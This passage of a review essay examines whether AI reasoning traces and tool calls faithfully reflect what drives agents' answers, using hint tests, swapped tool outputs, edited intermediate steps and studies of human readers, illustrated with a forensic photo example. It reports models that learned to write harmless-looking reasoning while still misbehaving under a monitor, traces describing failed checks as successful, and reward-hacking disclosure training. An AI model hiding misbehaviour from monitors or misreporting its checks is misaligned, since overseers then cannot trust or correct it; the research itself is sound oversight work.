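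Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models often leave out hints but dispute that this makes their reasoning unfaithful. They argue that a text summarizing a large computation has to omit things, and that what it includes may still be accurate. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the answers the hint influenced. They then tested those supposedly unfaithful texts in three other ways.

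In one test, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The reasoning therefore often contributed to the answer, even though it omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several responses influenced by the hint mentioned it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model with 16 responses, but stayed below 50% for the other two. With less conversational hints, such as metadata, it hardly rose. They take the steep rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. But if each response had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent responses would include at least one mention 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), while an investigator who received a single trace would still see no mention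 nine times out of ten. The flat curves are also inconclusive, because a chance close to zero stays low over 16 attempts.

Their strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can act. It may change the answer directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *P* be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. The two effects are

direct effect = *P*(question with hint, original reasoning) − *P*(question alone, original reasoning)

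indirect effect = *P*(question alone, reasoning written under the hint) − *P*(question alone, original reasoning).

To measure the indirect effect, the test gives the model no hint, only reasoning that it wrote when a hint was present and that never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this reasoning still made all three small models more likely to choose the hinted answer, so the written steps carried part of the hint's influence and were not just a justification added afterwards. For metadata hints, the direct effect was generally larger.

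One weakness is that the language model checking for mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test and a related one on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

The experiments weaken the case for concluding that reasoning which omits a hint played no part in the answer. They are less reassuring for someone who has to rely on the trace. If a hint shapes the reasoning, and that reasoning produces the hinted answer, the reasoning is slanted and the reader can't see why. Barez and colleagues respond only briefly, saying that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk.

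The two sides disagree less about practice than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. Both want other tests alongside the hint test. Barez and colleagues also point out that a high mention rate would not show that the rest of the reasoning was faithful, because the test checks only whether the model mentions the planted hint.

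The hint test can show that a particular cue changes a model's answers, and how often the model's reasoning leaves that cue out. The omission matters to a reader who needs to know about the cue, whether the reasoning is called unfaithful or incomplete. The test can't show that the remaining steps are false, and it can't detect influences that the testers didn't plant.

### A file name that moves the verdict

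Suppose the photograph of the man beside the van is genuine, and an agent calls it authentic when the file has a neutral name but forged when the file is renamed "van_edited.jpg". The trace for the second verdict cites the hard edge on the man's collar and the dark patch in a JPEG-ghost map. Both are there, so an audit of the cited evidence would find nothing made up. The action log might also look the same under both filenames, because the filters work on the pixels, which haven't changed.

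An examiner can detect the influence only by comparing the two runs, and would need to run the agent several times under each name because its verdict might also vary by chance. A case note that names the man as a suspect could have the same effect, as could a remark that an earlier examiner found the picture suspicious. That remark resembles the professor and previous-answer hints in Young's study. By Claude's judgments, the models in that study mentioned those two hints least often, although they were answering exam questions, not examining photographs.

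The file name is some evidence of forgery, because people do label edited pictures, but an investigator may count it twice. Suppose 10% of such photographs are forged, and the word "edited" is three times as common in the names of forged files as in those of genuine ones. Finding that word in a name then raises the probability of forgery from 10% to 25%. If the agent's verdict already takes the name into account and the investigator counts it again, the estimate rises to 50%.

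An agent might wrongly flag 15 of 300 genuine photographs when their file names are neutral, but 60 when the names contain "edited". Even if its reasoning mentioned the file name every time, all 60 verdicts would still be wrong. Withholding the file name and the case notes would remove the cause of the extra errors. Some fingerprint agencies similarly withhold the suspect's print at first.

### Training models to report influences

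Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to try to teach two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to disclose what influenced their answers. They made a second version of each question by adding either a random word or a biasing remark such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an addition that had changed its answer, or if it left out one that had not. Half of the additions had changed the answer, so a model gained nothing by mentioning every addition or none.

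The paper measures success by the correlation between whether an addition influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it. A model that mentioned 80% of the additions that influenced it, and only 20% of those that didn't, would score 0.6. After training, the scores for random words were 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The scores for biasing remarks were higher, at 0.66 and 0.61, but the paper gives the same two figures for another training method, so one pair may be a copying error.

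The other method trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their decision. They became much better at this, but their explanations still did not mention the additions they could now identify. Recognising an influence and reporting it unprompted seem to need separate training.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on random words scored 0.18 on biasing remarks. Qwen trained on random words showed no transfer to biasing remarks, and training on biasing remarks did not transfer to random words. A forensic agent trained to disclose suggestive file names might therefore still fail to mention an earlier examiner's opinion.

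The gains may also be partly an artefact. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues labelled which additions mattered, and they didn't update those labels as the models changed. A model could therefore score better if its decisions shifted to match the old labels. They also didn't measure whether training made the answers less accurate.

*Verbalization Finetuning*, a method from Turpin and colleagues (2025), trains models to say when they are exploiting a flaw in their scoring. Zaman and Srivastava caution that the method's tests closely resemble its training data. They would rather reward models for revealing real influences than for mentioning artificial hints.

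Rewards based on the text of the reasoning can also backfire. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised models whenever a monitor found signs of misbehaviour in their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Rewards like ATAR's are also limited because a judge that reads the explanation can't penalise an influence it has no information about.

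## Experiments that alter tool results or intermediate steps

To find out whether an agent's answer depends on its tools, researchers have to change what the tools return, instead of changing the question as hint tests do. Suppose the agent examining the man beside the van requests a sensor-noise map, writes that the noise pattern is missing over his jacket, and answers "forged". It might have given the same answer after seeing a normal map, or no map at all.

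Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, distinguish three routes from an image to an answer:

- **Input to answer.** The model answers from the photograph and the question alone, perhaps because the man's outline looks pasted.
- **Tool result to answer.** The noise map shows something that moves the model towards "forged" or "authentic".
- **Call to answer.** The model writes that it will check the jacket for missing noise. That sentence stays in its context and makes "forged" more likely, whatever the map shows.

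A trace that cites the noise map implies that the map's content affected the verdict. Statisticians would call the map a mediator, something that carries part of a cause's effect to the outcome. Comparing an agent with and without tools can't establish that the content had an effect, because removing the tools removes both their results and the act of calling them.

### Giving vision agents the wrong crop

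Wang, Peng and colleagues tested six open multimodal models on five collections of questions about fine detail in images. The only tool operation they studied was cropping and enlarging part of the image. They first compared each model's accuracy with and without the tool. The change in accuracy with the tool ranged from a loss of 3.7 percentage points to a gain of 21.3, depending on the model and the collection.

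They then let each model request crops as usual, but returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image. The table gives the results on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, real crops | Accuracy, random crops | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
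| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 |

DeepEyes did as well with random crops as with the ones it requested. Thyme's accuracy hardly changed either, but it made only about one call per ten questions, so there were few crops to replace. Across the five collections, random crops changed the two models' accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

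Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64 percentage points. The model often detected that a crop didn't match its request and made another call, and it reached the limit of 12 calls on 85% of the questions. A run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When Wang, Peng and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy rose to 36.6% for Mini-o3 and 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Running out of calls therefore explains most of Qwen3-VL-8B's loss but only a small part of Mini-o3's.

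Even with forced answers, Mini-o3 and both Qwen models did worse than they had without the tool. The irrelevant crops seem to have misled or distracted them, much as ATAR was less accurate with random forensic tools than with none. Accuracy also depended on the kind of false result. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 61.8% when every crop was solid black, twice as high as with random crops, but only 28.8% when every crop was pure noise.

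The written reasoning did not always reveal the problem. In one example, DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of and zoomed in to confirm that it was rubber. The tool returned random coloured pixels, but DeepEyes wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material" and gave its answer. The answer may have been reasonable, since DeepEyes could still see the original picture, but the trace reads as though the zoom had been a successful check.

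### Measuring what one result contributed

Replacing every crop also changes what the agent does next. To isolate a single result, Wang, Peng and colleagues froze a run at one tool call and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct answer at that point. Their measure is the gap

*g* = P(correct answer) − P(most likely wrong answer).

They measured it before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop returned for the same request. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two changes:

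VEG = (*g*_real − *g*_before) − (*g*_random − *g*_before) = *g*_real − *g*_random.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a 45% chance and its strongest rival 35% before the call, so *g* is 0.10. After the real crop the figures are 80% and 15%, so *g* rises by 0.55 to 0.65. After a random crop they are 60% and 30%, so *g* would have reached 0.30 anyway. The content of the real crop therefore contributed 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35.

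For DeepEyes, the gap grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, a difference (VEG) of 0.053. About 87% of the apparent benefit therefore appeared without the relevant image. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute that part to the act of calling the tool, but some of it may come from the measurement, because the "before" reading forces the model to answer when it is about to request a tool. That problem affects real and random crops equally, so it cancels out in VEG. Qwen3-VL-8B's gap grew by 0.200 after real crops and 0.001 after random ones, so nearly all of its benefit came from what the crops showed.

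VEG can also be negative. It averaged −0.20 in runs where Qwen3-VL-8B gave a wrong final answer. In those runs, the model was using the crops, and they pushed it away from the correct answer.

Wang, Peng and colleagues used these measurements to sort runs into four groups. In "Calling Without Looking", either the gap already exceeded 0.95 before the first call, or no crop produced a VEG of at least 0.01. In "Looking Without Planning", at least one crop helped, but the model either kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up its calls. "Calibrated" runs used a helpful crop and stopped in good time. The fourth group made no calls.

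| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

Tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V* by 6.9 points. The calibrated runs, a fifth of the total, contributed 7.6 points, while the other groups together lost about 0.7. An improvement in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the tool mattered in any particular run.

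The name "Calling Without Looking" is misleading for some runs in that group. A crop that pushed the model towards a wrong answer has a VEG below 0.01, so the group includes runs in which every crop did this, even though the model used what it saw. It also includes checks that a model made when it was already confident. Human examiners run confirmatory tests too, and these are worthwhile if a contrary result would change their minds. A random crop seldom contradicts the answer, so the experiment can't show how the model would have responded to one that did.

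### Believing wrong results

Other experiments gave models plausible but false tool results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models corrupted output from a web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. They often did so on questions they had answered correctly without tools. In some traces, the model questioned the false result or even stated the correct answer.

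Agents that examine images seem less easily swayed. *ToolGate* (2026) reports that most visual tool calls left the model's immediate answer unchanged. In 309 cases, the model was right before the call and the tool's output was wrong, and the answer became wrong in 43 of them (13.9%). That rate is rough, because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed about 35% of the cases in some respect. The rate may be lower because a model can compare a crop with the original picture but often has nothing to compare a search result with. A sensor-noise map is more like the search result, since the model can't see the noise pattern for itself.

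A small mistake in a tool request can have similar effects. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that put one wrong but valid setting into an agent's first call. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, and 286 of 516 previously correct answers became wrong. It was rare for agents to notice the problem and repeat the call correctly. In image forensics, the equivalent would be a ghost test run on the wrong part of the photograph. An examiner could find that mistake in the action log, though the agent's commentary might not mention it.

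The log may also contain a correct result that the agent never used. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that answered questions using a water chemistry simulator, whose reports can be extremely long. Some agents received the reports directly, others as saved files. A rerun of all 11,007 simulator calls showed that both groups produced the correct value about equally often, but agents working from files gave it as their answer less often. Replaying the log would confirm the value without showing whether the agent had read it.

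### Editing the agent's checklist

An agent's own notes can come between the evidence and the verdict, and an examiner who finds a mistake in them may want to correct it. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether the final answer follows when someone edits an intermediate step. Twelve open models worked on four tasks:

- marking the items of a chemistry grading rubric true or false, then giving the grade
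- answering yes-or-no questions about a claim, then judging the claim
- writing a database query, then judging a statement about a table
- tracing the variables in a short program, then predicting its output

In each task, a fixed rule turns the intermediate step into a final answer, so each edit implies exactly one new answer. For example, if an edit changes a two-point rubric item from true to false, the grade should fall by two points.

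The first faithfulness score is the share of cases in which the model's original answer follows from its own intermediate step. The second, strong faithfulness, also requires the new answer to follow from the edited step. If 80 of 100 grades match the model's own rubric, and in 60 of those cases the new grade also matches the edited rubric, the scores are 80% and 60%. Somov and colleagues report average gaps between the two scores of about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the tasks. The gap was smaller on the table task, where the models' answers seldom followed from their own queries even before the edit.

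These gaps exaggerate how often models ignored the edits, because the second score requires two successes. A model that adds up any rubric correctly 80% of the time would score 80% and then about 64% if its mistakes were independent, even if it never ignored an edit. The share of answers that matched the edited step, taken alone, gives a clearer comparison. These are the averages over the twelve models:

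| Task | Answer matches the model's own step | Answer matches the edited step |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% |
| Statements about tables | 29% | 48% |
| Program output | 46% | 30% |

The models followed an edited rubric almost as often as their own. They were much less likely to follow edits when they could reach an answer another way. When the task was to predict a program's output, the rate at which the largest model, Qwen3-235B, followed the trace fell from 74% to 17%, probably because it could read the program and work out the real result. Ignoring a false trace is sensible if the aim is a correct prediction, but it also means the trace didn't determine the answer.

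Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error into a correct step than one that fixed a wrong step. This makes editing less useful to a forensic examiner, who would edit the notes to correct a misread map.

In another experiment with eight models, Somov and colleagues had each model pass its rubric, answers, query or trace to an external program, which applied the fixed rule and produced the final answer. The gap fell below three points in most cases, including the claim-checking task, where it had reached 63 points for one model.

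Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. The external program removes arithmetic mistakes, but it also prevents the model from overruling its own notes. Combining a few yes-or-no answers is easy, so the second effect probably matters most when models check claims. Somov and colleagues also observe that models seemed reluctant to revise their verdicts on claims, and they think strong models were bypassing the trace on the programming task.

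A forensic agent could work in the same way. It would record what each tool found, and a fixed formula would combine the findings into a likelihood ratio. Every recorded finding would then affect the result by design, including any that came from a misread map. The formula would also need to account for tools that respond to the same property.

Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the edited step as the ultimate truth did not help consistently. Its strong score rose from 52% to 63% for grading but fell from 31% to 21% for claims. Training it to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the grading score to 73%. For claims, this training raised the share of answers that matched the model's own notes from 72% to 93%, but the strong score stayed at about 30%. An agent's notes can therefore match its verdict almost every time without determining it.

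### Reversing the first thought

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) altered free-form reasoning. A GPT-4o agent answered each question step by step. Khanzadeh then replaced the agent's first step with a contradictory one and let the agent continue. A second model judged whether the new answer meant the same as the old one, and Khanzadeh counted an unchanged answer as a violation of faithfulness. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

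In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause climate change, yet the agent ended with almost the same answer. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater" but also reports that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to the usual answer. If an agent openly corrects a false statement and answers accordingly, its trace may be faithful, but the test does not distinguish that agent from one that never used its reasoning.

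The size of the study is also unclear. The method describes 500 questions, but the discussion refers to an audit of 30 traces, too few to produce the three published rates. The contrast between mathematics and factual questions is more useful than the exact figures, and it agrees with the earlier results of Lanham and colleagues.

### Hiding the evidence

In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that estimates the probability of a finding, such as an enlarged heart, on a chest X-ray. The agent can consult a tool that returns a score and sometimes marks a region of the image. They measured errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

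In 77 cases where the agent had adopted the tool's evidence, Huang and colleagues covered the region concerned and ran the agent again. The Brier score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They take this as confirmation that the evidence was integral to the agent's decisions.

The experiment doesn't show that the change came through the tool. Covering part of an X-ray hides it from the agent as well as from the tool, so the agent could have been responding directly to the altered image. Huang and colleagues also didn't cover random regions for comparison when they tested the agent. When they tested the tool alone, covering regions marked by human annotators lowered its score by 0.133, while covering random regions lowered it by 0.084. The version of the agent they tested normally took its evidence from a source they describe as "non-visual", so it is unclear how the covered region had affected the decision.

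The agent was also too inaccurate for its reasoning to offer much guidance. Its best Brier score on VinDr-CXR, the study's main X-ray collection, was 0.383. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Covering the region that the tool had chosen left its score nearly unchanged, because the tool switched to the next-best region. A forensic agent could compensate in the same way. If researchers removed a suspicious patch from one map, the agent might run another filter and find a different reason for the same verdict.

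Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested three agents on office tasks in simulated systems, such as refunding a charge after checking that it was a duplicate. In 43 cases, they made one decisive record unavailable and changed nothing else. The agents still took the action in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs, depending on the agent. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record.

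A reader who checked only that the agent had made the right query would have approved nearly all of these actions. The records did matter, since withholding one reduced the rate of action by 37 to 45 percentage points compared with the original cases. In 22 cases the researchers also changed a record so that it contradicted the action. This had a larger effect than withholding the record, reducing the rate by 55 to 70 points.

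A forensic agent with the same tendency might answer "forged" after a noise test failed to run. Its log would still list the test, so an examiner would have to check for the test's output to discover the failure.

Lin, Cao and colleagues also had the requester say that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This reassurance made agents less likely to act, and one agent acted in only 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23. The claim may have drawn attention to the missing record, which would fit the larger response to contradiction.

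### Swapping the heatmap

None of these experiments involved a forensic task, although some forensic studies come close. ATAR's random-tool condition shows that irrelevant maps can lower accuracy, but not which individual verdicts depended on a map. Two studies intervened on detectors that don't call tools. *Why Fake?* (2026) added or removed concepts inside a deepfake detector to see whether its prediction flipped. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) deleted the parts of an image that a heatmap highlighted. It accepted the heatmap as an explanation only if deleting those parts changed the detector's score more than deleting the parts highlighted by the best trivial control, such as random noise.

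Forensic agents need such a test partly because of how they learn to write their traces. Wang and colleagues had a larger model write ForgeryVCR's training dialogues from a template that required it to express suspicion of the marked object, describe an anomaly there in each tool's map, and end with "The image is fake". An agent trained on such dialogues may learn that every map confirms the first suspicion, and its traces would then look the same whether or not it had read the maps.

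A direct test would keep the photograph the same, swap the heatmap and record the agent's verdict. The photograph should show as few signs of editing as possible, because an agent that can see a badly cut edge doesn't need the heatmap. Researchers could start with a genuine picture of the man beside the van. They would save a copy at JPEG quality 70, cut the man out of the copy and paste him into exactly the same place in the original. They would then save both the original and the altered version at quality 90. The two pictures would look alike, but a JPEG-ghost test should produce a dark patch over the man only in the altered one.

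The agent can now receive each picture with either map. The percentages below are invented and show the share of runs that end in "forged".

| Photograph | Ghost map supplied | Agent that uses the map | Agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Its own, without a patch | 10% | 60% |
| Genuine | Swapped, with a patch | 80% | 60% |
| Altered | Swapped, without a patch | 10% | 60% |
| Altered | Its own, with a patch | 80% | 60% |

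The agent that uses the map gives mostly wrong verdicts when the maps are swapped. That is the desired result here, because it could not have detected the swap from the picture. The other agent's verdict doesn't depend on the map, even if its trace cites a dark patch each time. When the supplied map has no patch, citing one would also be an invented observation, which an audit could count.

A second version of the test would supply a map that clearly belongs to another photograph because it shows the outline of a different scene. A good agent should reject this map or request it again, as Mini-o3 often did with the wrong crops. An agent that passes only the first version may accept any tool output, even from a faulty program.

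The researchers would also have to decide whether the agent can run other tools after the swap. If it can, the real output of those tools may outweigh the false map. The researchers could measure the effect of that map alone by asking for a verdict immediately, or measure how much the verdict depends on tools overall by letting the agent continue and making consistent swaps in every related tool.

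Repeated runs are essential because an agent may change its verdict even when nothing has been altered. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) measured this in an agent that answers questions about videos. Its answer changed 63.9% of the time when they scrambled the frames it had retrieved and reran the last stages, and 34.6% of the time when they reran the same stages with the frames intact. Only the difference, 29.3 percentage points, can be attributed to scrambling the frames.

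That average was stable, but results for single questions varied with the number of reruns. After three reruns with scrambled frames and three with intact frames, 372 of the 1,258 questions showed no difference between the two. With ten of each, 250 of those 372 did show a difference, and in 70 of them the answer changed more often with the frames intact. A few reruns therefore can't establish whether a particular verdict depended on its evidence.

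Suppose an agent answers "forged" in 90% of runs with the real map and 70% with the swapped one. With 100 runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 9 to 31 points. With 10 runs of each, it is about −14 to 54, which is compatible with no effect. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how models read financial charts, notes that a result near zero may mean either that the stated evidence had no influence or that the test was too small to detect it.

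The forensic system in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026) would suit the swap test well. It runs seven specialised detectors on each image, and a language model audits each detector's output. Another model, acting as judge, receives the image, the scores that survived the audit and any heatmaps, then gives a verdict and names the detector it considers decisive. The paper also checks whether that detector is suited to the kind of manipulation in the image, since a system can reach the right verdict while crediting the wrong detector.

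The experiments remove parts of the system but don't swap the detectors' results. Swapping them would test the judge's statement directly. Researchers could replace the score and heatmap of the detector the judge named and, in a separate run, those of a detector it didn't name. If the judge's statement is faithful, replacing the named detector's results should change the verdict more often than replacing the other's.

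## Experiments on people who read a model's reasoning

An investigator would still have to decide whether to accept an agent's verdict, even if a swap test showed that the verdict depended on the agent's heat maps. Builders of forensic agents expect the trace to help investigators decide. Researchers have tested whether written reasoning helps people judge an AI's answers, but mostly with exam questions, job applications, mazes and news claims.

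### Accepting more answers, or judging them better

Showing people a model's reasoning can make them more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. It can also help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A study that reports only how often people agreed with the AI can't separate the two effects.

Suppose that people judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The figures below are invented.

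| What readers see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Reasoning that persuades | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| Reasoning that informs | 70% | 40% | 65% |

The persuasive reasoning leads readers to accept 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so their judgement is no better than with no reasoning. With the informative reasoning, readers accept 110 of the 200 answers, the same number as with no reasoning, but more of the accepted answers are right.

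If *q* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

share judged correctly = *q* × (right answers accepted) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − wrong answers accepted).

When the AI is right half the time, readers' accuracy depends only on the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. When it is right more often, persuasive reasoning can look beneficial because most of the answers it leads readers to accept are right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, readers in the table would judge 59% of answers correctly without reasoning, 69% with the informative reasoning and 71% with the persuasive reasoning. But with the persuasive reasoning they would also accept 65% of the wrong answers, which matters a great deal if a wrong answer means calling someone's genuine photograph a forgery.

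A useful study therefore reports how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, lists measures of both overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice). *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a planned study that would report both rates for people who see an ordinary chat, a chat with raw reasoning, or a linked record of the conversation, but it has no results yet.

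### Reasoning traces for exam problems

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could follow a model's reasoning but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was right and earned a bonus of $0.25 for every correct judgement.

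Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, arguments for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The second column of figures below is calculated from their published precision and recall, and the last column uses the same sensitivity measure, d′, as the comparison of image detectors.

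| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 0.3 |
| Arguments for | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.5 |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw reasoning traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only about 2 points more of the wrong ones. Another table in the paper puts acceptance of wrong answers at 54.2% without an explanation and 54.0% with a trace. Palod and colleagues nevertheless call both traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", and say that both make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The results for traces don't fit this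 description well. Those for one-sided arguments fit somewhat better, since the arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 5.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%), and lower with traces (41.9%) and with arguments on both sides (40.9%). Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure in the no-explanation group to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to conditions at random, so knowledge should have been about as limited in the other groups.

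Traces still did not help people catch wrong answers, and the whole improvement came from people accepting more right ones. Arguments for and against an answer led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, but people accepted fewer wrong answers, which would be better wherever a false accusation is worse than a missed forgery.

The sample is too small to confirm that difference. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. If all judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect would run from about 2 to 28 points for right answers and from about −12 to 16 points for wrong ones, so the effect on wrong answers could be harmful, helpful or absent. Traces and two-sided arguments differed by 8 points in the share of wrong answers people accepted, and the interval for that difference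 would run from about −5 to 22 points. The real intervals are probably wider, because each person gave eight judgements and some people accept answers more readily than others.

The data modestly support the idea that traces make people accept more right answers, but the effect on wrong answers is still unclear. Two-sided arguments, which a forensic agent could easily produce, are worth testing in a larger study. For the photograph of the man beside the van, the case against "forged" would include his dark jacket.

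Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, the type they found most helpful. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments and was given only the problem and R1's answer, not R1's reasoning.

### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran a much larger experiment, with 752 people and an analysis plan registered in advance. Participants acted as hiring managers. They saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience, and predicted whether a formula would select the candidate. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for each correct decision.

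After 20 candidates, participants also received a third rating, for personality fit. It had more weight in the formula than either of the others, and the AI never received it. Chen and colleagues told participants this. One group saw no reasoning from the AI, one saw a single line of argument, and one saw three lines of argument that ended in the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
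|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People rightly relied less on the AI once they had an extra rating that it lacked. Those who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance by less and gained less accuracy from the extra rating. Their gains were smaller by 2.0 and 3.2 points, and both differences were statistically significant. Longer reasoning did not clearly change agreement with the AI more than brief reasoning did.

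Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. But the gain may have been smaller partly because people who saw the reasoning started with higher accuracy, which left less room to improve. The gain was calculated by subtracting accuracy in the first 20 rounds from accuracy in the last 20, and the paper reports that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first rounds, when the AI was the better judge. The agreement rates avoid this problem, and they show that people who knew about the AI's missing information still agreed with the AI about 4 points more often when they saw its reasoning.

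Forensic examiners are often in the same position as these participants. The examiner of the van photograph may know that the phone was in portrait mode, or that the witness supplied a copy that a messaging service had recompressed. An agent given only the file is missing both facts. Either one should make the examiner discount some of the agent's tool results, but an orderly five-step argument may lead the examiner to discount them too little. These facts concern how the file was produced, unlike a suspect's record or confession, which examiners have good reason to ignore when judging the image.

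A common safeguard is to have people record their own opinion before they see anyone else's. Every participant in this experiment did that, and the reasoning still increased agreement. The safeguard didn't fully protect these participants, though it may be valuable for other reasons.

### Finding the flaw in a trace

A trace can prevent a wrong verdict only if its reader notices the errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a multimodal model's written reasoning to find out which ones people notice. The model had judged whether behaviour in illustrated scenarios was morally acceptable. Each of 800 participants saw one scenario with one piece of reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

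| Reasoning contains | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

The first row gives the false-alarm rate. Readers reported contradictions and invented details at rates over 50 points higher, but missing steps at a rate only 24 points higher. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text itself, but to notice a missing step they must work out what the reasoning should have contained. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state.

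Readers who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict about as much as readers of sound reasoning did (4.08 and 4.21). Those who noticed an error agreed less (3.30). Noticing the error may not have caused the lower agreement, because people who already disliked the verdict may have read more critically.

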